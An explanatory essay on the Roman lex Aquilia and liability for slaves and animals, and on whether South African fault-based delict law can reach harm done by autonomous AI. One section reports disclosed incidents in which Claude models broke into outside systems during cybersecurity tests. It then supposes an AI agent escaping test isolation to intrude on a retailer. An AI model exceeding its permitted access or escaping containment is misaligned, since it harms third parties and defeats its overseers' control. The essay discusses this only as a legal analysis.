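# The Roman Lex Aquilia and liability for harm caused by AI

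## What did the lex Aquilia punish, and how did it come to depend on fault?

The lex Aquilia was a Roman statute of the third century BC on wrongful damage to property. It fixed what a person owed for killing someone else's slave or herd animal, or for burning, smashing or maiming someone else's property. Roman jurists, private experts whose opinions carried weight in court, commented on it for some five centuries, and their commentary influenced the law of fault in the civil codes of continental Europe. Legal scholars who write about artificial intelligence have returned to this material to ask who pays when something that makes its own decisions causes damage. Roman owners constantly faced that problem because slaves and animals did harm that nobody had ordered. Roman law gave the victim special claims against the owner, through noxal liability for slaves and the actio de pauperie for animals.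 The lex Aquilia starts from the simpler case of a person who does the damage himself.

Romans treated such damage as a delict, a private wrong that obliges the wrongdoer to pay the victim. The nearest common-law term is tort. Mousourakis explains in *Grounds of Delictual Liability in Classical Roman Juridical Literature* that a victim's private action could both compensate him and punish the wrongdoer, without prosecution by the state. The delict under the lex Aquilia is called *damnum iniuria datum*, or loss wrongfully caused. Most of its later development concerned *iniuria*, the requirement that the loss be caused wrongfully.

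### A plebiscite of uncertain date

No copy of the statute survives, so scholars work from quotations by later lawyers. Gaius summarised it for students in the middle of the second century AD, in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*. The emperor Justinian issued his own textbook in 533, translated into English by Moyle (1913) as *The Institutes of Justinian*. The richest source is title 9.2 of Justinian's Digest, an anthology of extracts from earlier jurists, translated by Scott (1932) in *The Digest or Pandects*. Ibbetson (2003), in *How the Romans Did for Us*, judges that the quotations allow a more or less reliable reconstruction of the two chapters that matter.

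The lex Aquilia was strictly a plebiscite, an enactment of the plebeian assembly, proposed by a tribune named Aquilius. Its usual date of c. 287 BC is a convention, and these details are much of the evidence for dating it. Plebiscites came to bind patricians as well as plebeians through the lex Hortensia of 287 BC, which followed a secession, a mass walk-out of the plebeians. Two Byzantine texts connect Aquilius's law with a secession too. In 1867 Alfred Pernice combined these facts and placed the statute shortly after the lex Hortensia. Scholars now call this the traditional view, but a considerable literature attacks it because the Byzantine texts may be wrong (Tavaglione 2024, *Dating the lex Aquilia*). Tony Honoré preferred a link with the inflation caused by the Second Punic War, as Gordon reports in *Dating the Lex Aquilia* (2007), and there may have been a tribune called Aquilius around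 211 BC. Ibbetson finds the arguments for a later date less than compelling, but concedes that most modern scholars lean that way. Tavaglione (2025), in *La date de la lex Aquilia*, still treats the date as disputed.

### What the wrongdoer paid

Older Roman law set fixed penalties. Under the Twelve Tables, the code of about 450 BC, the penalty was 300 asses (bronze coins) for breaking a free man's bone and 150 for breaking a slave's. According to Ibbetson, the lex Aquilia probably replaced fixed penalties of this kind with a sum tied to the owner's loss. He adds that most scholars now think the law only changed how courts assessed damages for certain wrongs and did not make anything newly unlawful.

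Chapter one dealt with the killing of another person's slave or four-footed herd animal. The killer owed the owner the highest value that the slave or animal had reached in the past year. Sheep, goats, oxen, horses, mules and asses counted as herd animals, but dogs did not. Gaius also included elephants and camels, which were harder to classify because they were wild by nature but used as beasts of burden.

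An example with invented figures shows how the rule worked. A slave is worth 10,000 sesterces in spring, loses the use of a hand in summer, and is worth 6,000 in autumn, when the defendant kills him. The defendant owes 10,000, 4,000 more than the slave was worth when he died. If the defendant denies liability and loses, he owes double, or 20,000. If two men beat the slave to death and nobody can tell whose blow killed him, each owes the full amount, and payment by one does not release the other. The jurists regarded the action as penal for reasons like these, and according to Moyle's text, the owner therefore could not sue the wrongdoer's heirs.

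Julian, a jurist of the second century AD, discussed a case like the summer injury, in which a valuable slave artist lost a thumb and was killed within the year. The owner recovered what the man had been worth before he lost the thumb. Jurists also added losses that the text of the statute left out. According to Gaius, someone who killed one horse from a team of four also paid for the fall in value of the other three, and someone who killed a slave named as an heir also paid for the inheritance that the owner missed. Owners could not recover for sentimental value, so a father who owned his natural son as a slave recovered only the market price.

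Chapter two concerned a co-creditor who fraudulently released a debtor, and it fell out of use. Chapter three covered other damage, by burning, smashing or maiming, and based the payment on the thing's value within thirty days of the damage. Most details of that measure are disputed. The Latin could mean the thirty days before the damage or the thirty days after it. Chapter three also omits the word "highest", which appears in chapter one. Sabinus, a jurist of the first century AD, read the word into chapter three, but some members of the rival school let the judge choose a lower figure.

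A stranger difficulty arises when the damaged property survives. A chapter in *Wrongful Damage to Property in Roman Law* (2018) sets out the traditional Continental reading, on which the wrongdoer owed the property's full highest value however slight the damage. Suppose, with invented figures again, that someone breaks the wheel of a cart worth 1,000 sesterces and the repair costs 50. On the traditional reading, he owes 1,000 and the owner keeps the cart. The forward-looking reading avoids this result because the court can wait thirty days to see how much value the damage has taken away. In the Digest, Ulpian, writing in the early third century AD, allowed an owner to recover for a wounded slave who lost no value but needed treatment, treating the expense as the loss. Jurists of his day were evidently measuring loss, at least for wounded slaves, but this doesn't establish what the assembly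 had meant more than four centuries earlier.

### From wrongfulness to fault

Both chapters applied only to damage done iniuria. Most modern scholars think the word meant "without right" when the assembly passed the law, a reading that *Roman Law and Civil Law Reflections upon the Meaning of Iniuria* traces to the nineteenth-century jurist Rudolf von Jhering. On this view, a defendant who killed a slave had to pay unless he had a right to kill him, however careful he had been. He had such a right if he killed in self-defence and, in some circumstances, if he killed a thief at night.

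When someone does harm during a lawful activity, asking whether he had a right to act settles very little, and the court examines what he could have foreseen instead. In Digest 9.2.31, a man trimming a tree lets a branch fall, and it kills a slave walking below. The man's right to trim trees does not settle whether he is liable for the death. The passage gives two views. On the narrower one, he is liable only if he was working over a public place and failed to shout a warning. Quintus Mucius Scaevola, consul in 95 BC, would have held him liable on private land as well. For Mucius, fault meant failing to provide for what a diligent man would have provided for, or warning people when it was already too late to escape. Where there is no path, the pruner is liable only for deliberate harm, because he could not have guessed that anyone would come by.

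In a second group of cases, the defendant had a right but abused it. A shoemaker hit his apprentice on the neck with a last and destroyed the boy's eye. Teachers could punish pupils in moderation, but Ulpian had no doubt that the Aquilian action was available. His contemporary Paul explained that excessive severity in a teacher counts as fault.

Once fault was the test, jurists could look for it well before the moment of injury, and in more than one person. In Digest 9.2.11, some people are playing ball near a barber. One of them hits the ball too hard, it strikes the barber's hand, and the razor cuts the throat of the slave he is shaving. The barber held the razor, but Mela blamed whichever player was negligent. Proculus blamed the barber, and Ulpian saw some sense in that if the barber had set up his chair where people usually played or where there was heavy traffic. Ulpian added that a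 customer who sits down to be shaved in a dangerous place has only himself to blame.

The muleteer in Digest 9.2.8 shows how demanding the standard could be. His mules bolt and crush a slave because he lacks the skill or strength to hold them. He has to match a competent driver, so he is at fault even if he pulled as hard as he could. Nobody ought to take on a task when he knows, or ought to know, that his weakness will make it dangerous to others. Moyle's version adds the proviso that a stronger man could have held the animals.

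Some people could not be at fault, so their victims had no Aquilian claim against them. Pegasus, a jurist of the first century AD, asked how a man out of his mind could be at fault, and Ulpian agreed that he could not. Scott's translation of Digest 9.2.5 compares the damage such a man does to damage done by an animal or by a tile falling from a roof. Small children were treated the same way, but Labeo held a boy near puberty liable, and Ulpian accepted this if the boy was capable of wrongdoing.

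By the time of Gaius, the change was complete enough that unlawful killing could be defined as killing by intention or negligence, and anyone who did damage purely by accident went unpunished. Jurists called this requirement culpa (fault), which means negligence in its narrow sense and also includes intent in its broad sense. Ulpian wrote that even the slightest negligence counts.

It is less clear when the change happened, and some scholars deny that there was one. Paschalidis sets out the dispute in *What did iniuria in the lex Aquilia actually mean?* David Daube dated the shift to about 100 BC, based on Mucius and the case of the pruner. Geoffrey MacCormack came to think that iniuria had meant fault all along, citing the pruner, the barber and various collisions at sea. Maria Floriana Cursi argues that it first meant deliberate wrong, an affront to the owner by someone who usurped his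 power over the slave. MacCormack's cases all come from Mucius or later jurists, so they can hardly show what voters in the third century BC understood by the word. The majority view is not much better supported, because its direct evidence in the sources is largely the make-up of the word itself (in-iuria, "not by right"). The uncertainty concerns the statute's first century or two, and nobody in the dispute doubts that the jurists of the Empire required fault.

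### Damage done with the body

Besides fault, the action under the statute also required that the wrongdoer had done the damage with his own body. Julian defended this rule by pointing out that occidere, the verb for killing in chapter one, comes from caedere, to strike. The action covered pushing a slave off a bridge so that he drowned, because the push was bodily. It did not cover locking a slave up to starve or persuading him to climb a tree from which he fell.

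Labeo held that a midwife who put a fatal drug into a woman's mouth had killed her, while a midwife who handed it over for the woman to take had only provided a cause of death. Celsus held that a person who gives a sword to a madman also only provides a cause of death. Proculus was less strict when people controlled the instrument that did the harm. He held that sailors who negligently steered a ship into a boat were liable as if they had done the damage with their own hands. If a rope had broken or no one was at the helm, the victim had no action against the ship's owner.

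Victims of indirect harm could still obtain a remedy from the praetor, the magistrate who controlled access to the civil courts. He granted actions modelled on the statute (actiones utiles) or framed on the facts of the case (actiones in factum). The starved slave's owner could use one of these, and so could a claimant against the person who had armed the madman. In time these actions also covered losses without physical damage, as when someone knocks coins out of another man's hand into a river, or unchains a slave out of pity and lets him go. The coins and the slave are unharmed, but their owner has lost them. Ibbetson considers this step very important because, once physical damage was no longer required, wrongfulness and loss were almost the only limits on the claim. He argues that, on a straightforward reading of Justinian's Institutes, by the sixth century a person could sue for any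 loss wrongfully caused if no other remedy was available.

### From the Digest to the Code civil

When the study of Roman law revived in Italy late in the eleventh century, teachers at first explained the texts without changing their patchwork structure. The general principle emerged in canon law and among Spanish theologian-lawyers of the sixteenth century, who started from Thomas Aquinas's rule that a man must make good the loss he has caused. Hugo Grotius adopted the principle in *De Jure Belli ac Pacis* (1625), writing that any fault that causes damage creates an obligation to repair it. Samuel Pufendorf repeated it, and the natural lawyers of the Enlightenment passed it on to the drafters of the French Code civil of 1804 and the Austrian code of 1811.

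In France, two other writers came closer to the wording of the code. Jean Domat, in his *Lois civiles* of 1689, wrote that everyone must repair losses caused by his imprudence or other fault, however slight, which is much like Ulpian. Robert-Joseph Pothier, in his treatise on obligations of 1761, separated the délit, done with intent to harm, from the quasi-délit, done through imprudence. Article 1382 of the code (article 1240 since 2016) then obliged anyone whose fault caused damage to another to repair it, with no mention of the slaves, herd animals or thirty days found in the lex Aquilia.

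The lex Aquilia is called the root of fault liability because of this pedigree, but at least one eminent lawyer, Christian Thomasius, thought the whole story a sham. He and Arend made the case in *Larva Legis Aquiliae Detracta Actioni De Damno Dato, Receptæ In Foris Germanorum*, a dissertation presented at Halle in April 1703. They proposed to pull the mask of the lex Aquilia off the damages action then used in German courts. Thomasius set out what he thought the law common to all peoples required, showed that the Roman statute departed from it, then showed that German practice departed from the statute. He concluded that the German action resembled the lex Aquilia about as much as a bird resembles a quadruped, and that Germany had never received the statute. Johann Gottlieb Heineccius supported him by asking whether any court still set slaves and herd animals apart from other property, looked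 for the highest value in a year, or asked whether a body had done the damage to a body. He added that the Turks and the Chinese also made people pay for the harm they did, and had taken nothing from Rome.

Thomasius was right about the statute's own rules, since little that the plebeian assembly enacted was still in use by 1703. Some of Ibbetson's evidence strengthens Thomasius's case. Grotius cited mainly theologians for his general principle and used the Roman texts as illustrations, and the Laws of Hammurabi, more than a thousand years before Aquilius, already required a man who hired an ox to replace it if it died through his negligence. But the Babylonian rules on negligence mostly concerned people in charge of someone else's property. When a person did harm by his own act, liability under those laws generally depended on the result. Ibbetson credits the Romans with extending the question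 of fault to such harm, which the jurists did while interpreting the word iniuria in this statute. The claim of descent therefore holds for the jurists' commentary, with canon law and theology as further ancestors, but not for most of what the assembly voted on. Lawyers in South Africa and Sri Lanka still plead an "Aquilian action", which keeps the statute's name but is built largely from that commentary.

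## Who paid in Rome when a slave or an animal did the damage?

The muleteer, the barber and the pruner were liable for what they had done themselves. A slave could be just as careless, but his victims could not sue him and he owned nothing that a court could take, so they sued his master. People whose property an ox or a mule had damaged sued the animal's owner. Unlike an ordinary defendant under the lex Aquilia, either owner could hand over the slave or animal that had done the damage instead of paying for it.

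### Paying for a slave or giving him up

Lawyers called the claim against a master noxal, from *noxa*, a harmful act. It covered theft, robbery and personal outrage as well as damage to property. The slave had to have committed a delict, so the court judged his conduct as it would have judged a free man's. The master owed nothing if the slave had neither meant the damage nor been negligent. Otherwise the master was liable, however carefully he had chosen or supervised the slave. Klausberger (2025), in *Actio de Pauperie*, concludes that this liability was strict for the master but still required fault on the slave's part.

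Suppose, with invented figures, that a slave worth 5,000 sesterces carelessly sets fire to a neighbour's barn and does 8,000 of damage. If the master loses the case, he will surrender the slave, which costs him 5,000. Had the damage been 2,000, he would have paid it and kept the slave. Gaius defended this cap on the master's liability as just, since a slave's wickedness should not cost his owner more than the slave is worth. But the neighbour bears the other 3,000, though he is no more to blame than the master. Klausberger accepts that Roman law here put the owner's interests above the victim's. A second victim could do even worse because, according to Digest 9.4.14, the master gave the slave to whichever claimant obtained judgment first, and the court refused to enforce any later judgment.

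Klausberger argues that the main purpose of surrender in early Rome was to hand the culprit to the victim for revenge, and that the master paid only if he refused. Surrender probably became a cap on what the master owed only later. By Gaius's day, the master owed money but could escape the debt by surrendering the slave. In Justinian's time, a surrendered slave who raised enough money to cover the damage could obtain his freedom even against his new master's will.

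Liability followed the slave. If the master sold him before the victim sued, the buyer became the defendant, and if the master freed him, the former slave was himself liable. A buyer who had known nothing of the fire could claim against the seller, because a slave subject to a noxal claim counted as defective goods. The victim only had to find the present owner, not whoever had owned the slave on the day of the fire. An owner who lent the slave out remained liable as long as he could get him back. If an owner falsely denied having the slave in his power, or had got rid of him by fraud, the victim could sue without giving the owner the option of surrendering the slave.

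A master also lost that option if he had known what the slave was doing. He then owed the whole 8,000, as if he had started the fire himself, and he still owed it after selling or freeing the slave. The jurist Paul held that a master legally "knew" of an act only if he had the power to prevent it. In Scott's translation of Digest 9.4.4, Paul gives the example of a master who sees his slave doing damage on the far bank of a river but cannot stop him, and so does not "know" in this sense.

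The jurists disagreed about whether a slave who did damage on his master's orders had himself committed an offence. Celsus thought that under the lex Aquilia he had not, since he could have been killed for disobeying. Julian held that the slave was still a wrongdoer even though his master was liable, and Ulpian agreed.

### Damage by animals

The Twelve Tables already let a victim sue the owner of a four-footed animal, who had to pay for the damage or surrender the animal. This claim was called the *actio de pauperie*, after an old word for damage by animals. Ulpian defined *pauperies* as damage done without any wrong by the doer, because an animal lacks reason and so cannot do wrong (Digest 9.1.1.3). The victim therefore did not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Babylonian law had been easier on owners. Under the laws of Eshnunna and Hammurabi, the owner of an unruly ox was liable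 if he had been warned about it and done nothing.

Roman jurists also limited the claim to cases where the animal had acted contrary to its nature. The owner was liable if a horse kicked someone who was patting it, but if the horse kicked because of a wound, the victim sued the person who had inflicted it. If a careless driver caused a mule to tip its load onto a passer-by, the claim was for wrongful damage. Similarly, if a dog broke away from its handler when someone else could have held it more firmly, the handler was liable and the actio de pauperie was not available.

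The stock examples of animals acting against their nature are a horse that habitually kicks and an ox that habitually butts, even though these are habits. Klausberger takes "nature" to mean the tameness of a domestic animal. On his reading, the owner bore the risk that the animal would revert to wildness, even if it did so regularly. If a person's fault had set the animal off, that person paid instead. The victim's own carelessness could also defeat the claim. Some jurists gave nothing to a man who ran into a shop to escape a magistrate and was bitten by a fierce dog, unless the dog was loose. Courts could not divide the loss, so one side bore all of it.

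Scholars disagree about whether the early Romans saw the animal as the offender. Handing over an animal makes sense as revenge, and a law ascribed to Solon of Athens required the owner of a dog that had bitten someone to hand it over with a collar and a cord three cubits long, but gave the victim no money. A Roman law ascribed to King Numa declared that a man who ploughed up a boundary marker was forfeit to the gods along with his oxen. Klausberger thinks early law may well have treated animals as wrongdoers, but concedes that no direct Roman evidence supports this. Müller, an earlier scholar, was sceptical for that reason.

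Scholars also disagree about the classical period. Rudolf von Jhering saw the test of unnatural behaviour as a way of finding something like fault in an animal, and several recent scholars broadly follow him. They can point to Quintus Mucius, who held that when two rams or bulls fought and one killed the other, the dead animal's owner had a claim only if the other animal had started the fight. This rule seems to blame the aggressor, but Klausberger reads it as a way of tracing the damage to its source. He relies on Ulpian's remark that animals lack reason. That remark is strong evidence for Ulpian's own day, but Mucius wrote about three centuries earlier, and whether he thought an animal could be at fault remains an open question.

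Liability followed the animal, as it followed a slave, so the victim sued whoever owned it when he brought the action. If the animal died before the parties had formally fixed the issue for trial, the victim lost his claim. If it died later, Klausberger infers, the trial went on and the owner could no longer limit his loss by surrendering the animal. The praetor extended the action to animals without four feet. Free people could also use the action for their own injuries. They recovered medical costs and lost work but nothing for scars, because the law put no monetary value on a free person's body.

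This scheme did not cover wild animals. A bear that attacks people is acting according to its nature, and once it escapes it belongs to nobody, so the victim has no owner to sue. The aediles, the magistrates in charge of streets and markets, dealt with some of these cases through an edict against keeping dogs, boars, bears or lions near a public road. A keeper who broke the rule paid double for damage to property and whatever the judge thought fair for injury to a free person. He was liable without fault, whether or not he owned the animal, and he could not hand it over instead of paying. Klausberger explains the difference by the keeper's control over the animal, since the keeper was best placed to contain the danger and often made money from showing the animal.

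The *lex Pesolania*, a law on dogs, is also mentioned, but only in one late legal text. Cursi (2025) conjectures in *La Lex Pesolania de cane* that it required people to tie up dangerous dogs in public places during the day. Anyone who failed to do so would then have been personally responsible.

### Buildings, ships and inns

Sometimes the victim could not tell who had done the damage. If something fell or poured from an upper window onto a place where people usually walked, the praetor allowed the victim to sue whoever lived there for double the damage. The penalty for killing a free man was fifty aurei (gold coins). The victim did not have to allege negligence, and the owner of the building was not liable unless he lived in it. When several people shared the room, the victim could sue any one of them for the whole amount because, as Gaius wrote, nobody could know which of them had thrown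 the object. Once one of them paid, the victim could not sue the others, but the one who paid could usually make them contribute. An occupier who paid for something his guest threw could recover the money from him.

Ulpian justified the edict by the public interest in walking the streets without fear. Under a related rule, anyone who kept an object on a projecting roof above a passage, where its fall could hurt someone, owed ten gold coins even if it never fell.

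People who ran ships, inns and stables were liable for theft and deliberate damage by staff working there. Roman lawyers said the employer was in some sense at fault for using dishonest people, but the victim did not have to prove that the employer had chosen badly. The lawyers classed this liability, like the occupier's, as quasi-delict, an obligation resembling one from delict, because the defendant usually paid for what somebody else had done.

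### What a master owed on his slave's contracts

Many slaves ran businesses. Wax tablets from the area of Puteoli, near Naples, record that in the 30s AD a slave named Hesicus lent 10,000 sesterces to a grain dealer, Gaius Novius Eunus. A few days later he lent Eunus another 3,000, with Egyptian wheat pledged as security, and took over from another slave the lease of the warehouse space where the wheat was stored. Pelloso (2018), in *Serviles personae in Roman Law*, uses the tablets to show how far masters relied on slaves like Hesicus. These slaves were a small minority, but far more evidence survives about them than about the majority, who worked on large estates, in mines and quarries or on galleys. Schermaier (2023), in *The Position of Roman Slaves*, warns that this imbalance may distort the modern picture.

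At first, a master acquired whatever his slave's contracts brought in, but creditors could not sue him or the slave for what the slave had promised in return. Pelloso observes that nobody would willingly have dealt with a slave on those terms. From the middle or late Republic, the praetor therefore gave creditors several actions against the master. The master owed the full debt if he had appointed the slave as captain of a ship (actio exercitoria) or manager of a shop or other business (actio institoria), and the slave had made the contract within that appointment. He also owed it if he had authorised the particular contract (actio quod iussu). Ulpian thought the rule especially necessary for ships because, in Scott's translation, people who deal with a captain often have neither the time nor the place to check his standing.

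For other contracts, the master was usually liable only up to the value of the slave's peculium, a fund of money, goods, land or even other slaves. The master let the slave manage this fund almost as his own, but it legally belonged to the master. A creditor could sue on the peculium (actio de peculio) even if the master had known nothing of the deal. The master first deducted what the slave owed him. But if he knew that the slave was using part of the fund to trade, he had no priority over that part and had to share it with the other creditors in proportion to what each was owed.

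The master also owed whatever the slave had spent for the master's benefit. If a slave borrowed ten aurei, paid off five that his master owed and wasted the rest, the master owed the first five in any event, but the other five only up to the value of the peculium. In about AD 222, a man named Callistus, who had made a contract with a slave, asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could recover more than the peculium from the slave's owner. According to Zwalve's *Callistus's Case*, the owner had told him that he was liable only up to that amount.

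The peculium rules did not apply to delicts. They limited what a master owed on his slave's business debts, while noxal liability governed harm the slave did to strangers. Ulpian made this distinction in a case about something thrown from an upper room that a son had rented while still under his father's authority. Such a son could also have a peculium, but the victim could not sue the father on the basis of it, because the claim did not arise from a contract.

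Because of this difference, a victim could recover less than a creditor who was owed the same amount. Suppose the slave who burned the barn is worth 5,000, trades with a peculium of 20,000 and owes his master nothing. A supplier he owes 8,000 can recover all of it from the peculium. The neighbour whose barn burned has also lost 8,000, but the master can give him the slave instead of paying and keep the 20,000.

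### One cart, three drivers

Suppose an ox-cart runs into a neighbour's stall and crushes pottery worth 8,000. If the owner is driving, the neighbour sues him under the lex Aquilia and must show fault. Driving too fast is enough, and so is a lack of skill or strength like the muleteer's. The owner then owes the full loss and cannot hand over the cart or the ox instead. If he drove competently and the axle broke because of a hidden crack, he owes nothing.

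If the owner's slave is driving, the neighbour has to prove the same kind of fault in the slave. The owner can then pay 8,000 or hand over the slave, who is worth 5,000. But the owner owes the whole 8,000 if he was sitting beside the slave and could have told him to slow down.

In the last version, nobody is driving. The ox is standing quietly in harness, then bolts and drags the cart into the stall. Ulpian allowed the actio de pauperie where an ox did damage with a wagon, so the neighbour can sue without proving that anyone was careless. But if the ox is worth 1,000, the owner will surrender it, and the neighbour will be 7,000 short. If a passer-by had jabbed the ox with a stick, the neighbour would have to sue the passer-by instead, and the owner would keep the ox.

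## Can a test of human fault reach harm done by an autonomous AI?

South Africa and Sri Lanka still use the Aquilian action for negligently caused loss. It descends from the Lex Aquilia, under which a claim for harm done by an ox-cart failed when the driver was competent and a hidden crack broke the axle. In *Rewriting Delictual Liability in the Age of AI*, Dharmawardhane and Jayamaha found no Sri Lankan statute or case on injuries caused by AI-driven robots, so a victim there would have to rely on this action. By April 2026, South Africa had only a draft policy on AI. Its courts require a claimant to prove conduct, wrongfulness, fault, causation and loss.

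### The five elements

Conduct means a voluntary human act or omission. Meyer (2024), in *Civil Liability for Delicts Caused by Emerging Digital Technology*, concludes that an AI system therefore cannot commit a delict. Khan (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Law of Delict*, first treats AI as a tool that cannot act autonomously, but then describes it as making decisions independently. A court can avoid deciding whether an AI system's behaviour counts as conduct if it finds an earlier human act, such as designing the system badly or using it in the wrong place. The Roman jurists likewise relied on an earlier act when they blamed the barber for where he had put his chair.

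Dharmawardhane and Jayamaha illustrate wrongfulness with a factory robot that mistakes a worker for an object and hits him. The injury infringes his right to bodily integrity, but he must also show that the community would condemn how it happened. They would judge this by the kind of harm and by who controlled the risk. Nobody acts wrongfully if a child suddenly runs in front of a heavily loaded robot and a human driver could not have stopped in time either, or if the robot learned the dangerous behaviour by itself and nobody could have foreseen it. But an operator acts wrongfully if he uses the robot in a playground despite clear warnings, and so does a developer who knew it would work near children and trained it inadequately. This approach makes foreseeability part of wrongfulness, but courts also consider it under fault, so a claimant who cannot prove it fails on both requirements.

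The test for negligence comes from the 1966 South African case *Kruger v Coetzee*. The court asks whether a *diligens paterfamilias* (a careful head of a household, the law's reasonable person) would have foreseen the harm and taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Mucius applied much the same test to the pruner. Meyer points out that developers may escape liability if they designed and tested the system properly, trained their staff and checked quality before release. Dharmawardhane and Jayamaha think it absurd to expect anyone to predict exactly what a self-learning robot will do, though they accept that some accidents are foreseeable in general terms.

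One proposal is to judge developers and operators by a professional standard, as English courts judge doctors, but no agreed standard exists yet, so one would have to be written. Khan also wants negligence standards specific to AI, along with specialised tribunals, and suggests that the maker of a self-driving car might owe more care than a human motorist. These reforms would clarify how careful a developer must be, but a victim would still recover nothing from a developer who had been careful enough.

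Causation is hard to establish when an accident has several possible causes. Dharmawardhane and Jayamaha imagine that the robot misidentified the worker, the worker ignored safety rules and the owner neglected maintenance. Lawyers could cross-examine a human in the robot's place, but they cannot follow a decision through the many layers of a neural network. Dharmawardhane and Jayamaha propose building in tools that estimate, after the event, how much each input contributed to the decision. An expert would check the result against records from the beginning and end of the process. They concede that many people doubt the accuracy of such explanations, so a court would probably have to rely heavily on the expert.

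Even if the factual cause is clear, the court must decide whether the defendant should be legally responsible for the harm. Khan raises the possibility that the AI's behaviour is a *novus actus interveniens*, a new event that breaks the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Loss is the easiest element, since medical bills and missed wages can be counted as they would be after any other accident.

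Khan would also revise South Africa's Consumer Protection Act, and Meyer recommends following the European Union's legislation. But Zitzke writes in *Tort Law Reform in South Africa* that judges have made most of the country's law of delict, and that its legal culture considers this law flexible enough to adapt. A South African court may well have to decide its first AI case using the reasonable person test from 1966.

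### An intrusion during a test

Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet (discussed in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). Suppose a Johannesburg firm makes a similar mistake and its AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, enters a retailer's computers. The retailer pays investigators 400,000 rand and loses 600,000 rand in profits while its systems are down.

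The relevant conduct is the firm's decision to start the test without making sure it was isolated. Wrongfulness is harder to establish here than for the injured factory worker. South African courts readily treat bodily injury and physical damage as wrongful, but a claimant with a purely financial loss has to persuade the court that the defendant owed a legal duty to prevent it. The retailer would argue that the firm controlled the whole test and that the retailer could not protect itself from a test it did not know about.

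Fault is easier to establish. The firm could not have known which company the agent would enter, but it was testing the agent's ability to break into computers. A careful tester would have foreseen that the agent might break into real computers if it could reach them, and would have checked whether it could. After Anthropic's disclosures, a tester would find it even harder to call the danger unforeseeable.

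The retailer can also prove causation without explaining how the agent chose its target, because the agent could not have reached anyone if the isolation had worked. A court would probably reject the defence that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation, since the isolation was there to prevent this kind of intrusion. Ramages, Beretta and Brink, three lawyers at the South African firm Bowmans, make the related argument in *The agentic shift* that a business which controls an agent's configuration, permissions and use is unlikely to escape liability because someone else supplied it. If the retailer can establish wrongfulness, it should recover the million rand, and the agent's autonomy will have made little difference to the outcome.

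Now suppose nobody was careless. Two engineers checked the isolation separately, the firm used well-tested software and monitored the agent throughout, and the agent escaped through a flaw no reasonable check would have found. The retailer has lost the same million rand, and would have lost nothing if the firm had not run the test. But it cannot prove fault, so its Aquilian claim fails. Dharmawardhane and Jayamaha would probably say wrongfulness is missing too.

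The retailer's lawyers would then look for an earlier mistake, much as the jurists blamed the muleteer for taking on mules he could not hold. They might argue that a careful firm would not have run this agent on any machine connected to the outside world. If the court agrees, it will find the firm careless. But if courts find some earlier mistake every time an agent escapes, they are imposing strict liability while still calling it negligence.

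Other South African claims do not clearly help. The Consumer Protection Act makes producers and sellers strictly liable for unsafe goods, including software. Meyer explains that the Act does not protect an innocent bystander who did not buy, use or benefit from the product, and the retailer is such a bystander. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for a delict that an employee commits at work, even when the employer is not at fault. Meyer thinks this rule cannot apply because it requires a human employee.

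Ramages and colleagues disagree, concluding that an organisation using an AI agent would very likely have to pay. They rely on a South African statute of 2002, which attributes an automated system's messages to the organisation that programmed it, and on the relationship between principal and agent, which courts already accept as a basis for vicarious liability. But they name no decision in which a court has reached their conclusion, and they describe the statute as confined to contracts. Vicarious liability also normally requires somebody to have committed a delict. In the second version of the example, the engineers have not, and a court would have to make new law to hold that the agent had.

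### Is strict liability a return to older law?

If the firm were strictly liable, it would have to pay in both versions. In *Back to (for) the Future*, Deibel (2021) compares strict liability for AI with Roman law before the lex Aquilia. Deibel writes that the early Romans looked only at the act, the damage and the causal link, because these were easier to establish than a state of mind. The lex Aquilia then laid down general principles, and culpability became the usual condition of liability. When scholars propose strict liability for AI, they mean liability irrespective of fault "in the pre-lex Aquilian sense".

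This chronology is too simple. On the majority view, the jurists, not the statute, introduced fault, and strict liability survived alongside it in the claim for damage by animals. The comparison works better if fault and strict liability are treated as two kinds of rule rather than as successive periods.

Deibel also treats culpa as a mental state and says that trying to prove such a state in a machine now seems absurd. But the jurists simply compared the muleteer with a competent driver. A court could do the same with a self-driving car, without asking what the car intended. If the car drove less competently, the court would still have to decide which person should pay.

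Deibel suggests holding the manufacturer liable, since it controls the technology more than users do and can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. The victim would not have to prove that the product was defective, and compulsory insurance and a compensation fund would support the scheme. These arguments about cost and control do not depend on what Roman law was like before the third century BC. Deibel recognises that such rules need their own justification, citing Grotius's view that liability for others without fault requires special reasons.

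### Fault that the defendant could not disprove

Cursi (2026), in *IA*, traces modern strict liability to the Roman law of fault. She considers slaves a poor model for AI and looks instead at people who were liable for what others had done: the occupier of a room from which something was thrown, and those who ran ships, inns and stables. She also looks at the person responsible for an object placed dangerously above a street.

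She argues that Roman jurists could not separate wrongfulness from fault, because they treated conduct as wrongful if and only if it was blameworthy. So when the praetor wanted to ensure that victims were paid, the jurists assumed that the defendant had chosen or supervised people badly and did not let him prove otherwise. In modern terms, they used an absolute presumption of fault. Suppose an innkeeper hires a groom with excellent references and watches him closely, but a guest's horse is still stolen. Under an absolute presumption the innkeeper has to pay the guest, whereas a rebuttable one would let him avoid paying by showing how careful he was.

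Cursi thinks the change from the first rule to the second began with Thomasius. Thomasius held that people should repair the damage they cause even by pure accident, which made it possible to think of liability without fault as a separate category. Pothier then read the Roman rules as really based on fault and concluded that a defendant must be able to disprove fault. In Cursi's view, modern lawyers inherited the Roman language of bad choice and bad supervision but lost the guarantee of payment which that language had served. They still argue about whether liability for others is strict, and have now extended the same uncertain rules to AI.

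Some Roman texts fit her account well, such as the remark that an innkeeper was in some sense at fault for using dishonest staff, and Ulpian's statement in Digest 9.3.1 that the occupier is liable because the fault lies with him. But neither passage describes a presumption of fault. Strict liability and an absolute presumption of fault also produce the same result in every case, so the outcomes cannot show which one the jurists had in mind.

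The actio de pauperie is a more serious difficulty for Cursi, because the animal's owner paid although nobody assumed he had been careless. If Klausberger is right that the owner bore the risk of his animal, Roman jurists could accept strict liability without inventing fault. Cursi could answer that this liability came from ownership, which she treats separately from the cases she relies on, but her theory would then explain only a small group of praetorian actions.

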